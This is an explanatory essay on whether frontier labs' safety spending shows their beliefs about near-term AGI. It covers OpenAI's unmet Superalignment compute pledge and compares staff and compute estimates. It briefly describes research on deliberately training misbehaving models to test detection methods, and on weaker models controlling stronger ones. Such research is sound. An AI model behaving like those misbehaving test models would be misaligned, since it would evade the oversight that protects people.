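# Safety spending as a test of whether AI labs believe AGI is near

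## Why would safety spending reveal what a lab believes about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies (usually called labs) trying to build AGI, have said that it may arrive within years and could be catastrophically dangerous. Critics reply that a company that believed this would spend far more on safety than the labs do. They consider a lab's budget better evidence of its beliefs than what its chief executive says in interviews.

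Safety work here means research and engineering meant to keep AI systems under control and prevent harm. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make the systems more powerful. Both need staff, money and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities work, safety work and paying customers. A chip running a safety experiment can't serve a customer or train a stronger model at the same time, so a lab's willingness to give up those uses is evidence of what it believes about AGI.

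Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) traces the method to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 and 1948 how a shopper's purchases at one set of prices limit what the same shopper would buy at another. Unlike that shopper, who knows what the goods are, a lab setting a safety budget does not know when AGI will come or what it will do, and this uncertainty causes most of the difficulties with the critics' argument.

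### The argument

In its strong form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The labs say that AGI is near.
2. The labs say that AGI is dangerous, perhaps to the point of human extinction.
3. Anyone who believed both things would spend heavily on safety work.
4. The labs do not spend heavily on safety work.
5. So the labs do not believe what they say.

The premises imply only that a lab rejects at least one of the two claims. A lab that expected AGI next year but thought it harmless would also fit them.

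The second premise also holds better for some labs than for others. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), three Google DeepMind leaders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks, so low safety spending at Meta would not contradict what they have said publicly.

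This strong form has no single recognized author. The closest signed statements come from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, though he argues more from the labs' products and conduct than from their safety budgets. In 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Newport wrote in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a company that still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck" from such things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has answered complaints of this kind by saying that products make people smile and help pay for compute, as quoted in The Independent.

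Newport later wrote about whether the labs believe AI is dangerous, rather than whether they believe AGI is near. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. In another version of the essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he argues that if the labs believe their warnings, they must stop work at once and lobby with all their resources to make the other labs stop too. Otherwise, he argues, they are not really concerned, and want to impress investors before a stock-market listing or to attract engineers. This standard is much harsher than the third premise, since no safety budget, however large, would meet it.

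The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She is accusing labs of neglect, though, and a lab could neglect safety while believing what it says about AGI. *If the superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, rejects inferring a lab's beliefs from its behavior, arguing that a lab expecting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) would still have to attract investors, hedge its bets and compete with its rivals.

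### Why critics discount the labs' words

Talk of imminent AGI is useful to a company that needs money. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, calls it central to the labs' "sales pitch for investment". In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* discussed the two companies' warnings alongside their filings to go public. Anthropic had just published a paper arguing that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without meaningful human oversight.

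The usual explanation for why a company would advertise that its product might kill everyone is that the danger makes the product seem powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example from the report OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. OpenAI told an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The magazine calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". The linguist Emily Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) that the warnings also distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

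Marketing alone explains the labs' warnings poorly. The blogger Scott Alexander collects the main replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He adds that the labs' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the concerns go back decades and that he thinks the executives are scared of what they are building, even if they sometimes exaggerate. Another LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, asks why Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek make no such warnings if the warnings are good marketing.

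The same post also treats safety spending as evidence that the labs are sincere. Its author argues that if the talk of danger were only marketing, the labs would not spend much on safety research or delay releases, and they do both. The critics read the same safety budgets as proof of disbelief. Neither reading is justified without some idea of how much a lab would spend if it believed AGI was near.

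The critics still have a fair reason to want evidence that costs money to produce, because what Altman says in public seems to vary with the audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, point out on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When he spoke to Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and talked about privacy, disinformation and jobs. The omission also counts against the theory that he plays up extinction to sell his product.

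### A model of the choice

A small model shows what a believer's budget depends on. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a lab chooses an amount S to spend on safety so as to make this total as small as possible:

p·q·L·exp(−S/k) + S

Here p is the lab's own estimate of the chance that AGI arrives soon, q is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and L is the loss in dollars that the lab assigns to that catastrophe. Their product is the loss the lab should expect if it spends nothing on safety. Each k dollars of safety spending cuts the remaining expected loss to about 37% of what it was. The final S is the amount the lab spends on safety.

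Another dollar of safety work is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. The saving from one more dollar is (pqL/k)·exp(−S/k), which falls as S rises. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best budget:

S = k·ln(pqL/k)

If pqL is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative number and the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar.

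Suppose k is $1 billion, L is $1 trillion and q is 10%. A lab that sees a 1% chance of AGI soon should spend nothing. At 10% it should spend $2.3 billion, and at 50% it should spend $3.9 billion. So the critics are right about the direction of the effect. With everything else fixed, a stronger belief that AGI is near never lowers the budget and usually raises it. But a fivefold rise in p, from 10% to 50%, adds only $1.6 billion.

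The trouble is that nobody outside the lab knows the other quantities. The table keeps k at $1 billion and varies the rest.

| Chance of AGI soon (p) | Chance of catastrophe given AGI (q) | Loss the lab counts (L) | Best safety budget (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $1 trillion | $0 |
| 10% | 10% | $1 trillion | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $1 trillion | $3.9 billion |
| 50% | 2% | $1 trillion | $2.3 billion |
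| 50% | 10% | $20 billion | $0 |
| 1% | 10% | $3,400 trillion | $8.1 billion |

An outsider who sees a budget of $2.3 billion cannot tell whether the lab thinks AGI is unlikely and rather dangerous (10% and 10%) or quite likely and fairly safe (50% and 2%). Given k, the outsider can work out the product pqL from the budget, but cannot isolate the lab's view of timing.

The last two rows show how much a lab's safety spending depends on its values. A lab that counts only a $20 billion loss to its owners spends nothing, even though it sees a 50% chance of AGI. The $3,400 trillion is roughly the value of 340 million American lives at $10 million each, the figure US policymakers commonly use, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). A lab that counted all of those lives would spend $8.1 billion on safety if it saw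 a 1% chance of AGI, more than twice what the lab in the third row spends at a 50% chance.

A lab may also spend less because it doubts that money can buy much safety. If the lab in the third row thought that k was $50 billion, its best budget would fall to zero. It would still believe in AGI and in the danger, but it would think that safety research was not worth buying at that price.

### Beliefs and preferences in economics

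Economists knew about this problem long before anyone raised it about AI labs. Manski illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish, or weighing both players' payoffs equally) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, but two of those four are entirely selfish and do so only because they fear a refusal.

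A low safety budget is ambiguous in the same way. Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, as surveys have done since the early 1990s for events such as losing a job. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. But unlike a worker estimating her chance of losing her job, a lab has something to sell. The critics turned to spending because they distrusted the labs' stated beliefs, but they can't interpret the spending without knowing what the labs believe.

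Statistical methods can get around this problem in some settings. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) showed that in certain models of repeated choice, a researcher can recover both beliefs and preferences from behaviour alone, and applied the method to women's decisions about paid work. The method requires knowing how often people in a given situation make each choice. A handful of labs, each setting its own budget in a fast-changing industry, don't provide comparable data.

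### How much is "heavily"?

The third premise also needs a number. OpenAI set one for itself in 2023, when it pledged 20% of its compute to safety, and outsiders have proposed others.

The best-known proposal comes from 25 researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and including Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Their 2023 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The proposal addresses public funders as well as the labs, and it covers more than safety work in the narrow sense, since its list of research problems includes reducing bias and representing the values of the people whom AI affects.

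Bengio and colleagues do not base the one-third figure on a calculation or on an expectation that AGI will come soon. They write that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, and that preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. A lab that spends less than a third therefore disagrees with them about priorities, but it may be as confident as they are, or more so, that AGI is close.

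Jones calculates the best amount to spend, but for society as a whole. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The model uses the same exponential curve as the one above, but adds a part of the risk that no amount of money removes. His baseline assumes a 1% risk realised after ten years, half of it removable. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year, even if the person gives no weight to future generations. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. In 33.1% of them, the best amount was zero, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

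His variations bear on the critics' inference. Moving the danger from twenty years away to five raises the best annual share of GDP to spend on safety from 10.2% to 16.9%. Raising the risk from 0.5% to 2% raises that share from 8.3% to 23.2%. At least over those ranges, spending in this model responds more to how dangerous people think AI is than to how soon they expect the danger.

Jones's percentages don't work as a spending target for a company, because his typical person counts the full value of their own life, while a lab's owners would bear only a small part of the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else. Jones notes the "huge externalities" of the labs' actions, meaning harms that fall on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Shulman and Thornley also address governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that ordinary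 cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes. A lab could accept all of these calculations, expect AGI within a few years, and still conclude that someone else should pay for most of the safety spending.

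## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, and pledged a fifth of the compute it then had to the problem the team would work on. The pledge let outsiders judge OpenAI by a standard it had set itself. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people who worked on the team or closely with it say it got only a small part of the promised compute.

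### The announcement

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that they had no way to control it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of shaping a model's behaviour, depends on people judging the model's output, which they can't do reliably when the model is much smarter than they are.

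The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team would also train some models to misbehave, to check whether its methods caught them. Sutskever and Leike set a goal of four years and admitted that they might fail.

OpenAI states the pledge twice in its announcement, in different words. At the top, it says it is starting the Superalignment team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says the compute is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and will be used "over the next four years". In the same passage, OpenAI calls the team its chief research bet but says it expects many teams to contribute.

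Early accounts of the pledge left out much of this detail. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira took it to mean 20% of OpenAI's compute for the Superalignment team. The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips on order. Even Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

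### The departures of May 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. He announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial".

Leike resigned two days after him and was much less polite. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts, in which he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, adding that his team had sometimes struggled for compute in the past few months and that the research was getting harder and harder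 to do.

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was dissolving the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on May 18, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, an online log of the events. They thanked him and said that safety work had to keep rising with the stakes of each new model. The safety work they described differed from his team's, with more testing of the models OpenAI was currently building and less theory about how to make much stronger future models safe.

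### How much compute the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Jeremy Kahn (2024) that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Kahn reported this in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on May 21. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between resets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published one notable set of experiments, in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

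Five of the sources said the problems got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over compute. Another source told Kahn that the trouble went back to the team's beginning. In that case, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge. If the shortage began in November instead, the team may have lost its advocate or been punished for his part in the coup.

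Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most people close to a team will think it deserved more. But some of them talked despite fearing that they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Others have since told much the same story under their own names. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". According to the summary in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said in an interview that OpenAI broke the 20% commitment, which had been key to recruiting many people.

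The first figure for the compute the team actually received came in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main passages in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Farrow and Marantz write that the promised 20% was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

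Leike told them that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". They also report that when he complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

According to the article, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. The published passage contains no denial of the 1–2% estimate or of Murati's remark.

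### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a method for calculating the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

A made-up example shows how much these readings differ. In it, OpenAI has 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, and that capacity triples every year. The table gives the share of total capacity that safety would get under each of the two steady readings if OpenAI met its pledge exactly.

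| Date | Total capacity | Pledge of 20 units a year, as a share of the total | Pledge of 5 units a year, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, so a lab could keep that pledge in full and still, after two years, spend less than 1% of its current compute on safety. Checking whether OpenAI gives safety a fifth of its compute today applies a far harder test than the one it set itself.

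Kahn's sources used the easier test and said that OpenAI failed it. Their statement is decisive if the pledge meant 20 units every year, but not if it meant 5 a year. In that case, the team would have been due only about 4 units after ten months, so even a team exactly on schedule would have been nowhere near 20.

In the example, 5 units are 5% of OpenAI's capacity when the team starts and just under 2% when it closes. If the team held 1% to 2% throughout, as The New Yorker estimated, it would have had less than the pledge required for almost its whole existence, even on that modest reading, and its poor chips would widen the shortfall. If capacity grew faster than in the example, though, 1% to 2% could have been enough.

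The pledge can also be read as allowing most of the compute to come in the last year. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027, and nobody can yet prove a breach. The pledge would also be easy to keep, since by July 2026 all 20 units together come to less than 1% of the total. But this reading fits badly with the pledge's purpose. Sutskever and Leike wanted to solve the problem within four years, and compute that arrived in the fourth year would have been little use for the experiments of the first three. It also doesn't fit Murati's reply, since an executive who expected to deliver the compute later could have told Leike to wait.

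### OpenAI's later account

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. If it did not plan to, they wanted to know what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. In the letter, OpenAI described the promise as devoting at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period". It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. Altman made the same point in a post on August 1. The letter's answer on the 20% gave no schedule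 or current percentage.

OpenAI has a point about the team, since its 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute and never said that Superalignment would get all the compute. It is harder to defend counting other safety work toward the pledge, which was for superintelligence alignment. The same announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse and bias. If that existing work counts, OpenAI could reach 20% partly by relabelling compute it was already using, which would add no research on how to control superintelligence.

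What OpenAI counts as safety work remains unclear. According to Tech Brew, when New Yorker reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the reporters that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Former OpenAI insiders Ilya Sutskever and Rosie Campbell testified under oath in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but the coverage of their testimony gives no figure for the 20%. Sutskever said the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Campbell, who had worked on AGI risks at OpenAI, said the company would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. Under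 cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products need a lot of compute, but said the mission did not necessarily need it, as Piedmont Exedra reports. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to profit, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise on compute.

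### Two more closures

OpenAI has closed two other teams that people often count alongside Superalignment, though neither closure is as telling.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In October 2024 its head, Miles Brundage, announced in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was leaving and that his staff would move to other teams. The economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He did not complain of a lack of resources. He did write that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leadership would probably not find this controversial. The company said it fully supported his decision to do policy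 research outside the industry, in a statement quoted in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

The Mission Alignment team lasted until early 2026, when OpenAI moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" and describes the team as a core safety unit. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, says the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. If that is right, closing the team took little or nothing away from technical safety research.

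### Did OpenAI's leaders believe in AGI?

The case is strong evidence that a lab's promise about safety spending can't be taken at face value. OpenAI chose and published the figure, and used it to attract and keep researchers. It then gave the team a small fraction of the promised compute, never settled how to count it, and did not give senators a percentage when they asked for one.

It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not expect AGI. The people who wanted more safety work did so because they thought AGI was coming, which supports the critics' view of how a believer behaves. Leike's parting advice to his colleagues was "Learn to feel the AGI", and Sutskever said as he left that OpenAI would build it. Brundage expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most. But the managers who refused the compute may have shared the forecast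 and still wanted the chips for a product launch or a stronger model. They may also have thought, as Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike suggests, that testing current models was a better use of money than research on superintelligence.

A budget that managers renegotiate every quarter is also a poor guide to what any one of them believes. By most accounts, the team's access to compute got worse when Sutskever lost his influence, which could have happened without anyone at OpenAI changing their mind about AGI.

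If Altman's public views did change, they changed on how dangerous superintelligence was. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". In the same post, according to Farrow and Marantz, he compared the unsolved problem of alignment to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram, whereas two years earlier OpenAI had written of human extinction. Someone who sincerely held both views in the 2025 post would expect superintelligence soon and see little reason to spend a fifth of the company's compute on controlling it.

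## How much do the labs spend on safety compared with capabilities?

Outsiders mostly have to estimate what the labs spend on safety. They have counted staff from public information, and since September 2026 they have also had Anthropic's figure for the compute it gives to safety work. Converting either measure to dollars takes guesswork, and the results vary widely depending on what people count as safety and what total they compare it with.

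### Staff

In her March 2026 Bloomberg column, Olson reportedly counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. She calls her count a rough estimate, but concludes that investment in safety jobs looks like "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

A September 2025 count of the whole AI safety field found about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, up from 400 in 2022, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Only 85 of the technical researchers were at the three leading labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Adding 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind brings the labs' total to 105, less than a third of Olson's figure. Six months of hiring and the inclusion of xAI might explain part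 of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Readers of the 2025 count objected that its numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too small. Its author replied that the estimates came from the labs' research agendas and publications, and covered teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The author conceded that the estimates might be too low, because the labs had grown quickly and many employees work on safety only some of the time. Someone who splits the week evenly between testing a model for dangerous abilities and improving its coding would count as zero by this method. The same person would count as half a worker if the method measured hours, and as one if it included everyone who does any safety work.

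Anyone counting safety staff also has to decide which jobs qualify. Content moderators stop people from using a chatbot for harassment or fraud, and security engineers stop thieves from copying a model. Both jobs prevent harm, but neither involves research on how to control a superintelligence. Job titles don't settle the question, because many lab researchers are called "member of technical staff" whatever they work on.

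The safety share depends just as much on which employees are included in the total. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a third of the 11,000 worked in research and engineering (an invented proportion), and all 373 safety staff were among them, the safety share of that group would be about 10%. A critic could therefore cite a much lower percentage than a lab's press office for the same safety staff, and both figures would be accurate.

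The narrowest counts cover only AGI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left, including Kokotajlo, had resigned. A safety team can shrink this way without anyone deciding to cut its budget, but resignations over a lack of support, such as Jan Leike's, are also evidence about a lab's priorities.

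### Compute

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development, which he calls pacing. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how it tracks the amount of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic included compute because its allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort, and because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

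Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. R&D compute is compute used for research and development rather than for serving customers. AI-driven R&D took about 12% over the same days. The two figures may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

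This estimate is better evidence than any headcount, because Anthropic can see its own workloads. But it covers only eight days, and a lab's safety share could change a lot from one week to the next as large training runs start and finish, even if its priorities stay the same. Anthropic also produced the estimate itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

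Safety work also tends to need less compute than capabilities work. Testing a finished model or studying its internal workings usually takes far fewer chips than training it. So 6% of the compute could support well over 6% of the researchers, and a lab could double its safety staff without doubling their share of the chips.

Six percent is well below the one third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed, though their proposal concerned money and also covered ethical use. Comparing 6% with the 1% to 2% that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received is unfair to OpenAI, because the lower figure is one team's share of the whole company's compute. If R&D takes half of Anthropic's compute, safety gets 3% of the company's total, across all its teams.

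Anthropic explained its methods so that other labs could measure the same things. OpenAI gave no percentage when senators asked for one in 2024. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thinks it inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's 6% may be higher than its rivals would report, but that is only a guess.

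### Money

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. He estimates that such spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

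The $10 billion pays for serving customers as well as for R&D, and the 6% applies only to the R&D part. If R&D takes 30% of the spending, safety compute costs about $180 million a quarter, and if it takes 70%, about $420 million. These numbers are illustrative, because the 30% and 70% are assumptions and the 6% was measured over eight days rather than a whole quarter.

They also assume that every unit of compute costs the same, but prices vary. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a brief from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic's $9.9 billion of third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending included $5 billion of short-term compute commitments. These cost Anthropic much more than similar compute bought under multi-year agreements. If safety researchers mostly used the cheaper chips, their work cost less than the illustration suggests.

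The compute estimates exclude salaries. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, but cannot separate out staffing for Anthropic. Headcount might capture only a small part of the cost of safety work. As a rough calculation, if each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year, all four labs together would spend about $93 million a quarter on safety staff, roughly half the lower estimate for safety compute at Anthropic alone.

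According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, but this duty does not set a minimum safety budget. A trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors, while the founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

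In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the original filing, from October, plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out most of the pacing plan unless the whole industry joins in. Companies write these documents for investors, who may not want to hear about expensive sacrifices, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though it does count against the idea that they talk up extinction whenever they want to raise money.

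Mowshowitz's summary of the finances suggests that Anthropic has enough cash to raise the safety share above 6%. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Even the higher estimate of safety spending, $420 million a quarter, comes to $1.7 billion a year, a little over 1% of that cash. But Anthropic has other commitments, including roughly $800 billion for compute. It also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

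### What the ratios compare

Critics often compare safety spending with a much larger number. Olson's "rounding error" compares spending on safety jobs with all the money that goes into making AI more powerful, so it may leave out the chips that safety researchers use while counting everything spent on capabilities. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin cites Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute and its massive internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that both were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing.

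The table shows how much safety's share depends on the total used. It assumes that Anthropic spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, half of it on R&D, and that safety gets 6% of the R&D half, or $300 million.

| What safety compute is compared with | Amount | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute, one quarter | $5 billion | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure, one quarter | $10 billion | 3% |
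| Revenue, one quarter | $17 billion | 1.8% |
| All compute commitments | $800 billion | 0.04% |

Under one set of assumptions, Anthropic spends about $16 on other R&D compute for each dollar of safety compute. The same assumptions imply that it commits about $2,700 to compute for every dollar it spends on safety, but that figure compares one quarter of safety spending with commitments that run for years, much of which will pay for answering customers' questions. The 16 to 1 ratio is fairer because it compares two uses of the same chips over the same period. It is still lopsided, and a critic could use it to make the same point.

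These totals leave out some of what a lab gives up for safety. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including very strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of the decisions. Although lost sales don't fund safety research, they belong in a test of how much a lab will sacrifice, and omitting them makes the lab look less committed than it is.

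As a lab grows, its safety share can fall even while its safety spending rises, which complicates comparisons over time, as it did with OpenAI's pledge. Suppose Anthropic had given safety 20% of its R&D compute in 2023 (an invented figure), and that R&D took half of all its compute both then and now. Safety compute would have cost about $43 million that year. At 6% of R&D compute and the spending rate of late 2026, it would cost $1.2 billion a year, nearly 28 times as much.

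If the hard problems stay the same size as models improve, 28 times the money should help safety work a great deal. But the falling share may be the better measure of progress if each more powerful model brings new dangers that researchers must study from scratch.

### Work that is both safety and capabilities

All of these figures depend on how safety work is distinguished from capabilities work, and much of what the labs do is both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers and better at following instructions, which is why customers will pay for it. Research on catching an AI agent's mistakes also makes the agent both safer and more useful, because companies will trust a more reliable agent with more work.

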